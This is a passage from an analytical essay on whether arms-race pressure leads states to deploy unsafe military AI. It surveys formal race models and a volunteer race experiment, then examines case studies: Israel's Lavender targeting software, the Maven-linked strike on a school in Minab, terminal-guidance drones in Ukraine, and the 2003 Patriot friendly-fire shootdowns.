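Suppose a rival has deployed an AI weapon, and a state can respond with a fast version that has a 10 percent chance of disaster or a careful version with a 2 percent chance. If a disaster is a loss of 100 points and falling behind is a loss of 20, the careful version reduces the expected loss from disaster by 8 points (0.08 × 100). The fast version fully prevents the loss from falling behind, while the careful one prevents only part of it. The state does better with the fast version only if the careful one gives up more than 8 of those 20 points, or 40 percent of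 the protection. If requiring operators to approve each shot reduced the weapon's protection by a tenth, a state that judged the risks correctly would keep the operators even during a race.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much bleaker result for AGI, in which competition drives safety work down to the minimum that developers can get away with. But that result holds if safety work slows the growth of capability and competitors care more about relative power than absolute safety. In the weapon example, competition eliminates only the precautions that weaken a state's protection by more than they reduce its losses from disasters. Precautions that also improve reliability should survive.

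Some military decisions have involved a severe trade-off between safety and speed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which let them respond even if they lost contact with Washington. Eisenhower knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war, but he accepted that danger for the sake of a faster response.

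### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team can raise its score by giving up safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

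A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

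s = µ / (e × n)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. When µ is high, talent matters more than corner-cutting, so teams have less to gain by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. With two teams and maximum enmity, it sets its safety level at half its capability, up to full safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and so accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Their formulas give the following overall risks, starting from a case with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1:

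| What teams know about capability | Starting case | Enmity cut to 0.2 | Corner-cutting matters more (µ = 1) | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 12% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 10% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk in their model is always lowest when teams don't know where they or their rivals stand. A team that knows it has a close rival is tempted to cut corners, while one that has no idea where it stands has little reason to gamble. If teams already know their own position, learning their rivals' positions can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity. At maximum enmity, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. At an enmity of 0.2, roughly the ratio of D to L in the two-state game, it slightly lowers the risk.

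These percentages are not forecasts for any real weapon. An enmity of 1 means that a government considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, which few governments would believe about a drone programme. The contest also has a single winner, whereas real armies can copy each other's weapons and keep fighting.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a better score improves a state's chances by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When everyone's capabilities are published, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others discover that they are close and cut their precautions.

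The second effect is stronger only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that level, states are safer when they know about each other than when they know only about themselves. A slightly better targeting program seldom decides a war, so the finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous probably applies to few of the weapons that armies are buying now.

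Emery-Xu and colleagues also use decisiveness to explain part of the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government began spending enormous sums. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states cut corners once they could see that extra effort would bring victory. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so we can't separate the effect of better physics from the effect of being at war.

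The atomic bomb is a common example of states accepting an extreme risk because of a rival. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some unease remained until the Trinity test of July 1945, as Stafford and colleagues recount. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the American project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so that fear can't explain why the test went ahead.

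### When a safer technology leads to more risk-taking

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives each team one decision. In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues instead model two states that can wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may move up a level after every period. In each period, it can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state can no longer cause a disaster once it reaches the top level, which gives it a reason to wait, but its rival may win first.

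In Stafford and colleagues' model, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers it by e, which is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The researchers look for stable combinations of strategies. Where there are several, they report the one with the lowest risk, so their results are best cases.

One would expect safety research to reduce the number of disasters, but in this model it can have the opposite effect. In one example, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk each time a state uses it. The risk of the most powerful version varies:

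- Below about 17 percent, both states always use the most powerful version they can build.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can afford to wait.
- Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version.

Engineers who cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would be more willing to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, which also occurs when drivers go faster because their cars have better brakes.

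The two-state game behaves similarly. With B = 15 and p = 0.16, mutual restraint is stable and neither state expects a loss. If engineers reduce p to 0.14, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both states deploy, and each expects to lose 28. Further reductions in p shrink this loss, which equals 2pL, but it reaches 0 only when the weapon is perfectly safe.

Risk compensation is a problem for only some safety research. If enmity is so high that states already use their most dangerous technology, making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are most likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who are still somewhat cautious and could become less so. They suggest that researchers might sometimes keep small safety advances to themselves until they can make the weapon much safer. With autonomous weapons, for example, partial progress could persuade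 governments to field something that is still dangerous. But an engineer can't easily know whether a government is already willing to use a weapon without a safety fix, and withholding the fix is clearly harmful if the weapon is already in use.

Fast safety research may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how quickly to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger rises in proportion to how far the technology is ahead of safety research, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology.

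Stafford and colleagues also examine whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning with its current technology, that state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a bitter rival whose cruder technology might still succeed will gamble on it at once. They compare this rival to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. If the rival catches up, the danger falls because it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better.

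A lead can therefore make a rival either give up or become desperate. If the United States is ahead of China in AI, as Emil Michael told senators, we can't use this model to predict which response to expect from China, because nobody has measured enmity or how well the Chinese systems would work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar possibility in a model of superintelligence, where the leader may pause while the trailing state races alone.

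The most consistent result in Stafford and colleagues' model is that lowering enmity between states never raises the risk of disaster and often reduces it. The results are broadly similar if there are more than two states, or if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Competition can therefore lead a state to accept a risk that falls only on itself. As an example, they cite the American air force's rapid shift to new aircraft during the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

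### A race between paid volunteers

Formal models show what calculating players would do, but real people may behave differently. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race.

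In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

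Unsafe choices also brought a risk of losing everything earned in the race, but only for players who won or tied. The risk equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

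Players in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and about 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the difference may not be due to risk alone.

Players often chose Unsafe, even though both could expect to earn more if they always chose Safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27 in the 60 percent group and only 7 in the 90 percent group. But if the other player always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of about 7 or 10 percent, depending on the group. The chance to gain so much from one Unsafe round may help explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference.

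Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, only when they explored the data afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, one extra step would raise that to 57 percent. The result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048), and failed it when they left the player's first choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimate pointed the other way, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

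The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe would have about a 65 percent chance if the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead. This fits the stag hunt, where a state's choice depends on what it expects from its rival. But all the factors together explained little of the variation between rounds, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causes.

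The experiment also can't show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. Under the rules, only winners could suffer a setback, so players who were losing risked little by choosing Unsafe. In a real war, an army whose drones attack its own troops suffers whether or not it wins.

Governments differ from these volunteers in ways that could push the result in either direction. The players risked a few pounds and had two minutes for each decision. A defence minister may have months and a staff of analysts, with thousands of lives at stake, which could make the minister more cautious. But a minister may also fear invasion or losing office, and a £2 prize can't reproduce that pressure.

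## Systems used in war despite known errors

In the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, armed forces used systems that they knew or had good reason to suspect were faulty. These wars are better evidence of what a government at war will accept than the behaviour of volunteers playing for £2. But a government can tolerate a faulty system for reasons unrelated to an arms race. It may want more targets than its analysts can find, or it may care little about the people the errors kill.

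### Lavender

The Israeli military used software called Lavender to help mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024). The article, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, is based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers.

The officers said that Lavender learned from data on known militants and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, depending on how many characteristics they shared with those militants. People with high scores became potential targets. Fortune (2024) and *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) both report that the list reached 37,000 names at one point. Because an officer still approved each strike, Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

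The army knew that Lavender made mistakes. Abraham's sources said the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some had the same name as a militant, and others used a phone that had once belonged to one.

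The true number could be higher or lower. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, which could have led the software to classify people like them as militants. The error rate also depends on how high a score the army required. Suppose Gaza had 500,000 adult men who belonged to no armed group. Wrongly marking 3,700 of them would affect only 0.7 percent of that group. If a lower cut-off raised this to 1.5 percent and added no real militants, 7,500 of these men would be on the list, and the share of wrong names would rise from 10 to 18 percent.

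An officer who reviewed Lavender's names told Abraham that he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each one, mostly to make sure that the target was male. According to the same passage, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. Checking for a man's voice might reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but it would not protect a man who shared a militant's name.

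One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same 26 shifts. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish who someone is, and the list kept changing, but a large army could have done a much better check than the one these officers described.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying in a statement quoted by The Conversation that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The two sides agree that the software combined intelligence on suspected militants but disagree about how much checking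 followed. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and no outsider has audited the system, so the 10 percent and 20-second figures remain allegations by people who say they used it.

One officer defended the software to McKernan and Davies, expressing "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is serious because grief and anger can distort a person's judgment, and human analysts also put the wrong people on target lists. But it only supports using software to help select targets, and doesn't explain why the check afterwards had to be so short.

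Palestinian civilians bore nearly all the harm from Lavender's mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender and three other Israeli tools, including Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerted the military when a marked person had gone home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If Lavender marked the wrong person, a strike on his home could therefore kill a household with no militant in it.

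An arms race explains little of this. Hamas had no comparable software for Israel to keep up with, and Abraham's sources said their superiors constantly demanded more targets. The military also had an earlier warning about its methods. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes a review of a targeting system that Israel used in 2021. The system was trained on many confirmed targets but on none that analysts had considered and rejected, because the military hadn't kept those records. Software trained this way has few examples of harmless things that look like targets. Blaise Misztal, whose group wrote the review, hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

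### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer to a robot when deciding whether to kill. Volunteers briefly saw a series of images labelled as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its label, and they had to say which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed it 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. A person who is right 70 percent of the time at first and gives way in 60 percent of disagreements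 would end up right in only 46 percent of those disagreements, which is worse than chance.

These volunteers were not soldiers, and the images were hard to remember, so deferring to the robot was not unreasonable if they thought it had seen more than they had. People trained in security work may be less easily swayed. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers advice from a mock predictive-policing system. The officers tended to follow the advice when it matched their own professional judgment, and did not blindly follow it when it differed. Explaining the advice had no effect on their trust in it.

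The police result is only partly reassuring. A police officer who knows a neighbourhood can compare the software's output with their own opinion, but an intelligence officer looking at the name of a stranger in Gaza may not have an opinion, and 20 seconds is too short to form one.

Automation bias does not fully explain the Lavender reviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets probably contributed as well. If commanders tell officers that they needn't look at the underlying intelligence, an officer who doesn't look is following policy, and training people to be more sceptical of software would not fix the problem.

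### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account is Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the investigation described to Bloomberg a series of small failures that began years before the war.

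The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, then set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).

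Centcom staff entered the site into Palantir's Maven with its old classification, and it later became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but the officials said Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. This resembles the second kind of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

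The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account of the warnings. It relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if some staff waited for a warning while others dismissed the ones they received. But if CNN's sources are right, the main failure was a decision to skip a known precaution, and automation bias explains less of the error.

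Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The reported facts establish that AI-enabled software sped up the work and that some people relied on it too much, but not that an AI model mistook the school for a base, since the error was already in the database. No one has shown that a language model played a part in this strike, though Anthropic's Claude was one of the models the military had added to Maven, even as Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over their contract. SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* claims that Claude let the military run combat simulations and intelligence assessments in real time, but gives no source and doesn't connect this use to Minab.

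Armed forces made this kind of mistake before they had such tools. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Maven may have made the error in Minab more likely to go unnoticed, because faster work gave people fewer chances to question an entry. We can't tell how much more likely without knowing how many errors slower staffs used to miss.

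People could have checked the school before the attack. At an hour per target, a team of ten could review 1,000 targets in two and a half 40-hour weeks. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had ten people until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts left it with one, who would have needed 25 weeks. Across the Pentagon, the cuts reduced such staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Nobody on these teams reviewed the school, partly because commanders had not involved them in planning. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the error, but mapping civilian sites was part of a review's purpose.

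The Biden administration expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The accident made the military more careful, which is consistent with the non-deployment claim, but a new administration undid most of the improvement within a few years.

The hurry also came from Washington. Speed and surprise had real value because the administration wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. But the United States could choose when to start the war, and it had years to correct the database. No Iranian AI forced it to finish its target list in minutes, and the school was a fixed site. Military competition is at most a distant cause in this case. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations partly to prepare for stronger enemies than Iran, and it then used the same software in this war.

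After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it had already caught some anomalies. If so, at least one precaution was compatible with very fast targeting, which contradicts the third premise of the arms-race reply. The military had gone to war without that precaution, and it didn't withdraw Maven after the accident. American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, according to an article in The Atlantic summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

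In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

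The Pentagon's report was nearly complete months ago, according to Bloomberg's sources. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. By 22 November the department had still not given an official cause for the strike, according to The Atlantic. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. Until it is released, the public account of AI's role depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software or another office.

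### Drones that lose their operator

In Ukraine, enemy jamming affects how much autonomy a weapon needs. Both armies use small first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone, and both jam the radio link that carries the video. Jamming is worst near the target, where the enemy has its jammers and the drone is flying low, so many pilots lose control in the last seconds. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming one of several causes.

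With terminal guidance, a drone can finish an attack by itself once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen. Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These are wartime estimates, not results of a controlled trial, and the rates probably vary a great deal with the weather, the target and the pilot's skill.

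Bondar's numbers seem to conflict with Transformer, which notes that drones such as the Bumblebee are less accurate than skilled humans. Both can be right, because a skilled pilot's accuracy is useless without a link. Let h be the chance that a pilot hits with a working link, a the chance that the software hits, and j the chance that jamming cuts the link near the target. The pilot alone succeeds with probability (1 − j) × h, and software that always takes over near the target succeeds with probability a. A third option is to let the pilot steer until the link fails and only then hand over to the software:

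chance of a hit = (1 − j) × h + j × a

If h is 80 percent and a is 50 percent, the software beats the pilot once jamming cuts more than 37.5 percent of links. The table shows cases above and below that point.

| Chance of losing the link | Pilot alone | Software always takes over | Pilot, then software if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 50% | 74% |
| 60% | 32% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% | 53% |

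An army therefore still has good reason to install software it knows is worse than its pilots. In this example, it has no reason to stop using pilots, since pilots and software together always do best. The software helps because it can continue an attack, and a person can still choose the target. Competition has pushed both armies toward more autonomy, but it rewards letting a drone choose its own target only if jamming prevents the pilot from finding one.

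Some drones already seem to select targets by themselves. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets without human help. Its evidence came from captured drones, but Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming to its allies. Nobody has published a hit rate for the V2U. The New York Times, quoted by Transformer in early 2026, found that autonomous weapons that can stay in the air for long periods and identify and rank many kinds of target on their own "have yet to appear".

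Armies can also beat jamming without giving the drone more autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so a radio jammer can't affect them. Russia began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it hasn't replaced terminal guidance. But its use shows that an army under severe pressure may deal with jamming by keeping the pilot connected to the drone.

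Terminal guidance has moved well beyond trials. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. The order is large, but it equals less than 2 percent of the roughly two million drones Ukraine made in 2024.

Here, the army using the software can itself be harmed when it fails. If the software loses its lock, the drone is usually wasted and the enemy vehicle survives, and may then fire at the soldiers who launched the attack. If the drone switches to the wrong vehicle, it might kill civilians or its own side's troops. Both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, sometimes of the same model, so software that recognises only the type of vehicle cannot reliably tell friend from enemy. Each army therefore has a selfish reason to let a pilot choose the target. That reason disappears where no friendly troops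 or vehicles are present, such as deep behind enemy lines, and only the danger to civilians remains.

Of these cases, Ukraine best supports the arms-race argument. Each side responded to the other, and Ukraine accepted imperfect software because it was fighting an invasion. But the alternative was a human pilot whose drones mostly failed, so the software may have been the more reliable choice. Deploying it also didn't require leaders to accept a grave new danger to themselves.

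### Errors that fall on other people

In all three wars, armed forces kept using systems after learning of serious faults or being warned about them. This evidence is strong enough to reject a simple version of the non-deployment claim, that known errors are enough to keep a system out of use. But a deployer's interest in withholding a faulty system depends on whom the errors harm, and in Gaza and Minab they mostly harmed civilians on the other side.

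Suppose an army gains 1 unit from each correct strike, and that 10 percent of its strikes are mistakes. If c is the cost of a mistake to the army itself, the average strike is worth:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × c

If a correct strike is worth 1 unit to the army and 10 percent of strikes are mistakes, the army gains on average as long as each mistake loses it less than 9 units. If a mistake kills foreign civilians and the army counts only a wasted bomb and some bad publicity, the loss might be 1 unit, and the average strike is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If a mistake kills the army's own soldiers, the loss might be 20 units, and the average strike with the same software and error rate is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. An army that accepts a 10 percent error rate in Gaza could therefore reject a 5 percent rate in a system that fires near its own troops, where the average strike would be worth 0.95 − 0.05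 × 20 = −0.05.

Commanders are also more likely to learn about friendly fire than about a strike that killed the wrong person. When a weapon kills friendly soldiers, their unit reports it at once, officers investigate, and families demand answers, as after American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The Israeli army may record a man killed by mistake in Gaza as a militant, which leaves it with less evidence that its software is failing and keeps the apparent success rate high.

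Lavender and Minab are weak evidence about whether governments would deploy a system that might turn on its operators or start a war that their own side would lose. Leaders who tolerate many foreign deaths may be very cautious about deaths on their own side, and the wars described here hardly tested that caution. No government in these wars knowingly risked its own destruction to improve its targeting.

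Errors that kill foreigners can also harm the country that makes them, however. The embassy bombing in Belgrade killed citizens of China, a nuclear power, and caused a diplomatic crisis between China and the United States. If Maven's list for Iran had contained an outdated entry for a building where Russian or Chinese officers now worked, the same failure to check might have brought Russia or China into the conflict. The planners who approved the list in a hurry could not have known that its errors would harm only people who were unable to strike back.

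## Why armed forces hold systems back

Soldiers often refuse to use equipment they distrust, even after their government has paid for it. Drones that units leave in storage add nothing to an army's strength, so reliability is part of military advantage. The third premise of the arms-race reply, that making a system safer takes time or reduces performance, may be false for many weapons.

Suppose a drone succeeds on 80 percent of its missions but strays toward friendly positions so often that units use it on only 30 missions out of 100. The army gets 24 successes. A more cautious version, which breaks off whenever the target is unclear, succeeds on only 60 percent of its missions. If units trust it enough to use it on 90 of the 100 missions, the army gets 54 successes, even though each mission is less likely to succeed.

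In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) expects trust to determine how widely armed forces use AI. A former army aviation officer, he describes helicopter units that deployed to combat without their Shadow drones because they had more reliable aircraft. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using the system in combat. Based on the speed argument, one would expect a captain facing attack to install the update promptly. But this is a single anecdote, and the Houthis could not defeat the United States.

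Soldiers' distrust of systems protects them only if the systems they distrust are the unreliable ones. Crews of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, trusted it too much.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system, much of it as an army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in lower and far more crowded skies, where it was easier to mistake one object for another.

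When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode because early studies had indicated that the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The non-deployment claim predicts this kind of caution, but it lasted only until the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and the Army came home confident in the system. It then shortened training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more careful.

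Patriot units went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks that would require a high degree of automation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. On 23 March, a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* recounts. The shootdown killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified their plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

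A press report on the British inquiry, archived by the AI Incident Database, said the Patriot crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. If it had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as the flight path changed, which might have saved both men.

Two days later, according to SpaceNews, another battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery, thinking it belonged to the enemy.

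Commanders had meanwhile added a safeguard. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked the target again. The following week, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the crews to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, the third person to die. The safeguard had put a person in control of the launchers, but he either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

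The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for a battery to ask for permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war.

The order gives the non-deployment claim some support, because a military at war sidelined a major weapon after it killed friendly aircrew, but doing so carried little risk. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, and the coalition controlled the air. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. Commanders would have found it much harder to keep Patriot out of use if missiles had still been falling on their troops.

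The Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators effective control and raising the crews' expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Army made more progress on control, adding checks before a launch and teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

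The Army did learn from the accidents, but only after it had deployed the automatic mode widely, and part of the lesson was already in its 1984 instructions. Its commanders mostly believed that the system worked and did not knowingly accept a grave risk for the sake of speed. However, the near misses of 1991 and Hawley's warning were good reasons for suspicion, and the Army ignored them. The case therefore fits the arms-race reply only in part.

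### Failures that tests miss

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries. The Board put the number of possible encounters between Patriot and friendly aircraft in the millions. There would have been about 2.5 million if every flight had passed every battery, but the true number was lower.

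Two wrongful shootdowns in 2.5 million encounters is a rate of one in 1.25 million. If such failures were random, a test with 1,000 encounters would have had less than a 0.1 percent chance of producing one, and testers would have needed about 3.7 million encounters for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

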